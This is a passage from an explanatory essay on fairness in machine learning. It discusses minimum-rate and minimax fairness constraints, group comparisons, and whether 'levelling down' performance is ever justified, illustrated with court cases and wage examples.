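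One proposal is to require minimum rates instead of equal ones. A developer might require a true positive rate of at least 75% in every group, then choose the most accurate model that meets this requirement. Making the rate worse for one group never helps to satisfy such a rule. A demonstration on the "adult" income data required a minimum share of positive predictions for each sex. As the minimum was raised, the share for women rose until it matched the share for men, after which both rose. Reaching a given degree of equality this way usually reduced accuracy more than using an equality constraint did. These results are for training data.

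A constant classifier can satisfy a minimum on one rate, so a useful rule needs minimums for both the true positive and true negative rates. Setting both at 75% is the same as requiring a worst-group accuracy of at least 75% over groups defined by label and attribute, which also limits the equalised-odds gap to 25 points. Someone has to decide what level is acceptable, and noisy data may make that level impossible to reach.

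Zhang and colleagues also favour minimax fairness for medicine. They point out that it is easy to equalise a minimax model's performance across groups by making it worse for the better-served ones, but much harder to turn an equal-performance model into a minimax one. Equalising error rates can also change the risk level at which a patient is treated, so that it no longer matches clinical guidelines. Some performance gaps between groups may have a medical explanation, such as older patients having several illnesses at once.

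### The case for comparing groups

There are reasons to care about a gap between groups besides strict egalitarianism, which is unpopular. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, argue that theories of justice usually say what individuals should receive, while comparing groups shows whether the system's mistakes fall unfairly on some people. Suppose that all students in a class deserve a B, but a teacher gives a C to everyone from one small group. The class looks nearly equal because grades vary little overall, but comparing the groups' averages reveals the bias.

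Improving the position of the worst-off person isn't always enough. In one example, six equally talented people earn 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 euros an hour. In one version, members of groups A and B alternate along this scale. In another, the three lowest earners all belong to B. The second version suggests unequal opportunities, but a rule that looks only at the worst-off individual can't distinguish the two, because the lowest wage is 10 euros in both.

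Group DRO compares group averages, so it would partly detect this problem. The lower of the two average wages is 30 euros in the first version and 20 in the second. But if the averages were 30 and 40 in one society and 30 and 60 in another, a minimax rule would again rank the two equally. The second society is better for one group and no worse for the other in absolute terms. An egalitarian could still object to it, particularly if the higher earners can outbid the others for housing or education.

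The same applies to classifiers used to allocate scarce opportunities. If a hiring system recognises 95% of the qualified men and 75% of the qualified women, men benefit partly because women lose out, since they compete for the same jobs. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that removing an unjustified advantage can be right in such cases. One of their examples is college sport, where colleges couldn't afford to give every team the budget of the most privileged men's teams. They think this reasoning rarely applies to medical diagnosis, because diagnosing one patient accurately doesn't take an accurate diagnosis away from another.

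Being treated worse than others can also be an injury in itself, and anti-discrimination law often recognises it as one. In *Heckler v. Mathews* (1984), men sought social security benefits that wives and widows could receive but husbands and widowers could not. The US Supreme Court held that the injury lay in the stigma of unequal treatment, so withdrawing the benefit from women could remedy it. On this view, levelling down can fully satisfy a claim to equal treatment.

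Mittelstadt and colleagues cite other cases to show how unsatisfactory levelling down can be. In one, a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools. The city closed them instead, and the Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. Everyone formally had the same access, but the closure expressed the city's unwillingness to let Black and white residents swim together. EU law gives more weight to people's actual opportunities, which makes levelling down harder to defend there.

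Levelling down can also serve as a temporary protest. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts considered whether same-sex couples could marry. A developer might similarly hold back a model's performance for a large, profitable group until the company improves it for others. Mittelstadt and colleagues allow that this could be justified, but a fairness penalty isn't enough by itself, because somebody has to use the resulting pressure to get the system improved.

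Hertweck and colleagues recommend measuring both how well a system meets its main aim and how unevenly its failures fall across groups. They treat how to balance the two as a moral choice. One option they mention is to limit the gap between groups and then choose the best model within that limit. A loose limit might rule out severe disparities without forcing developers to make an accurate model worse, but a strict one can exclude a model that is better for every group.
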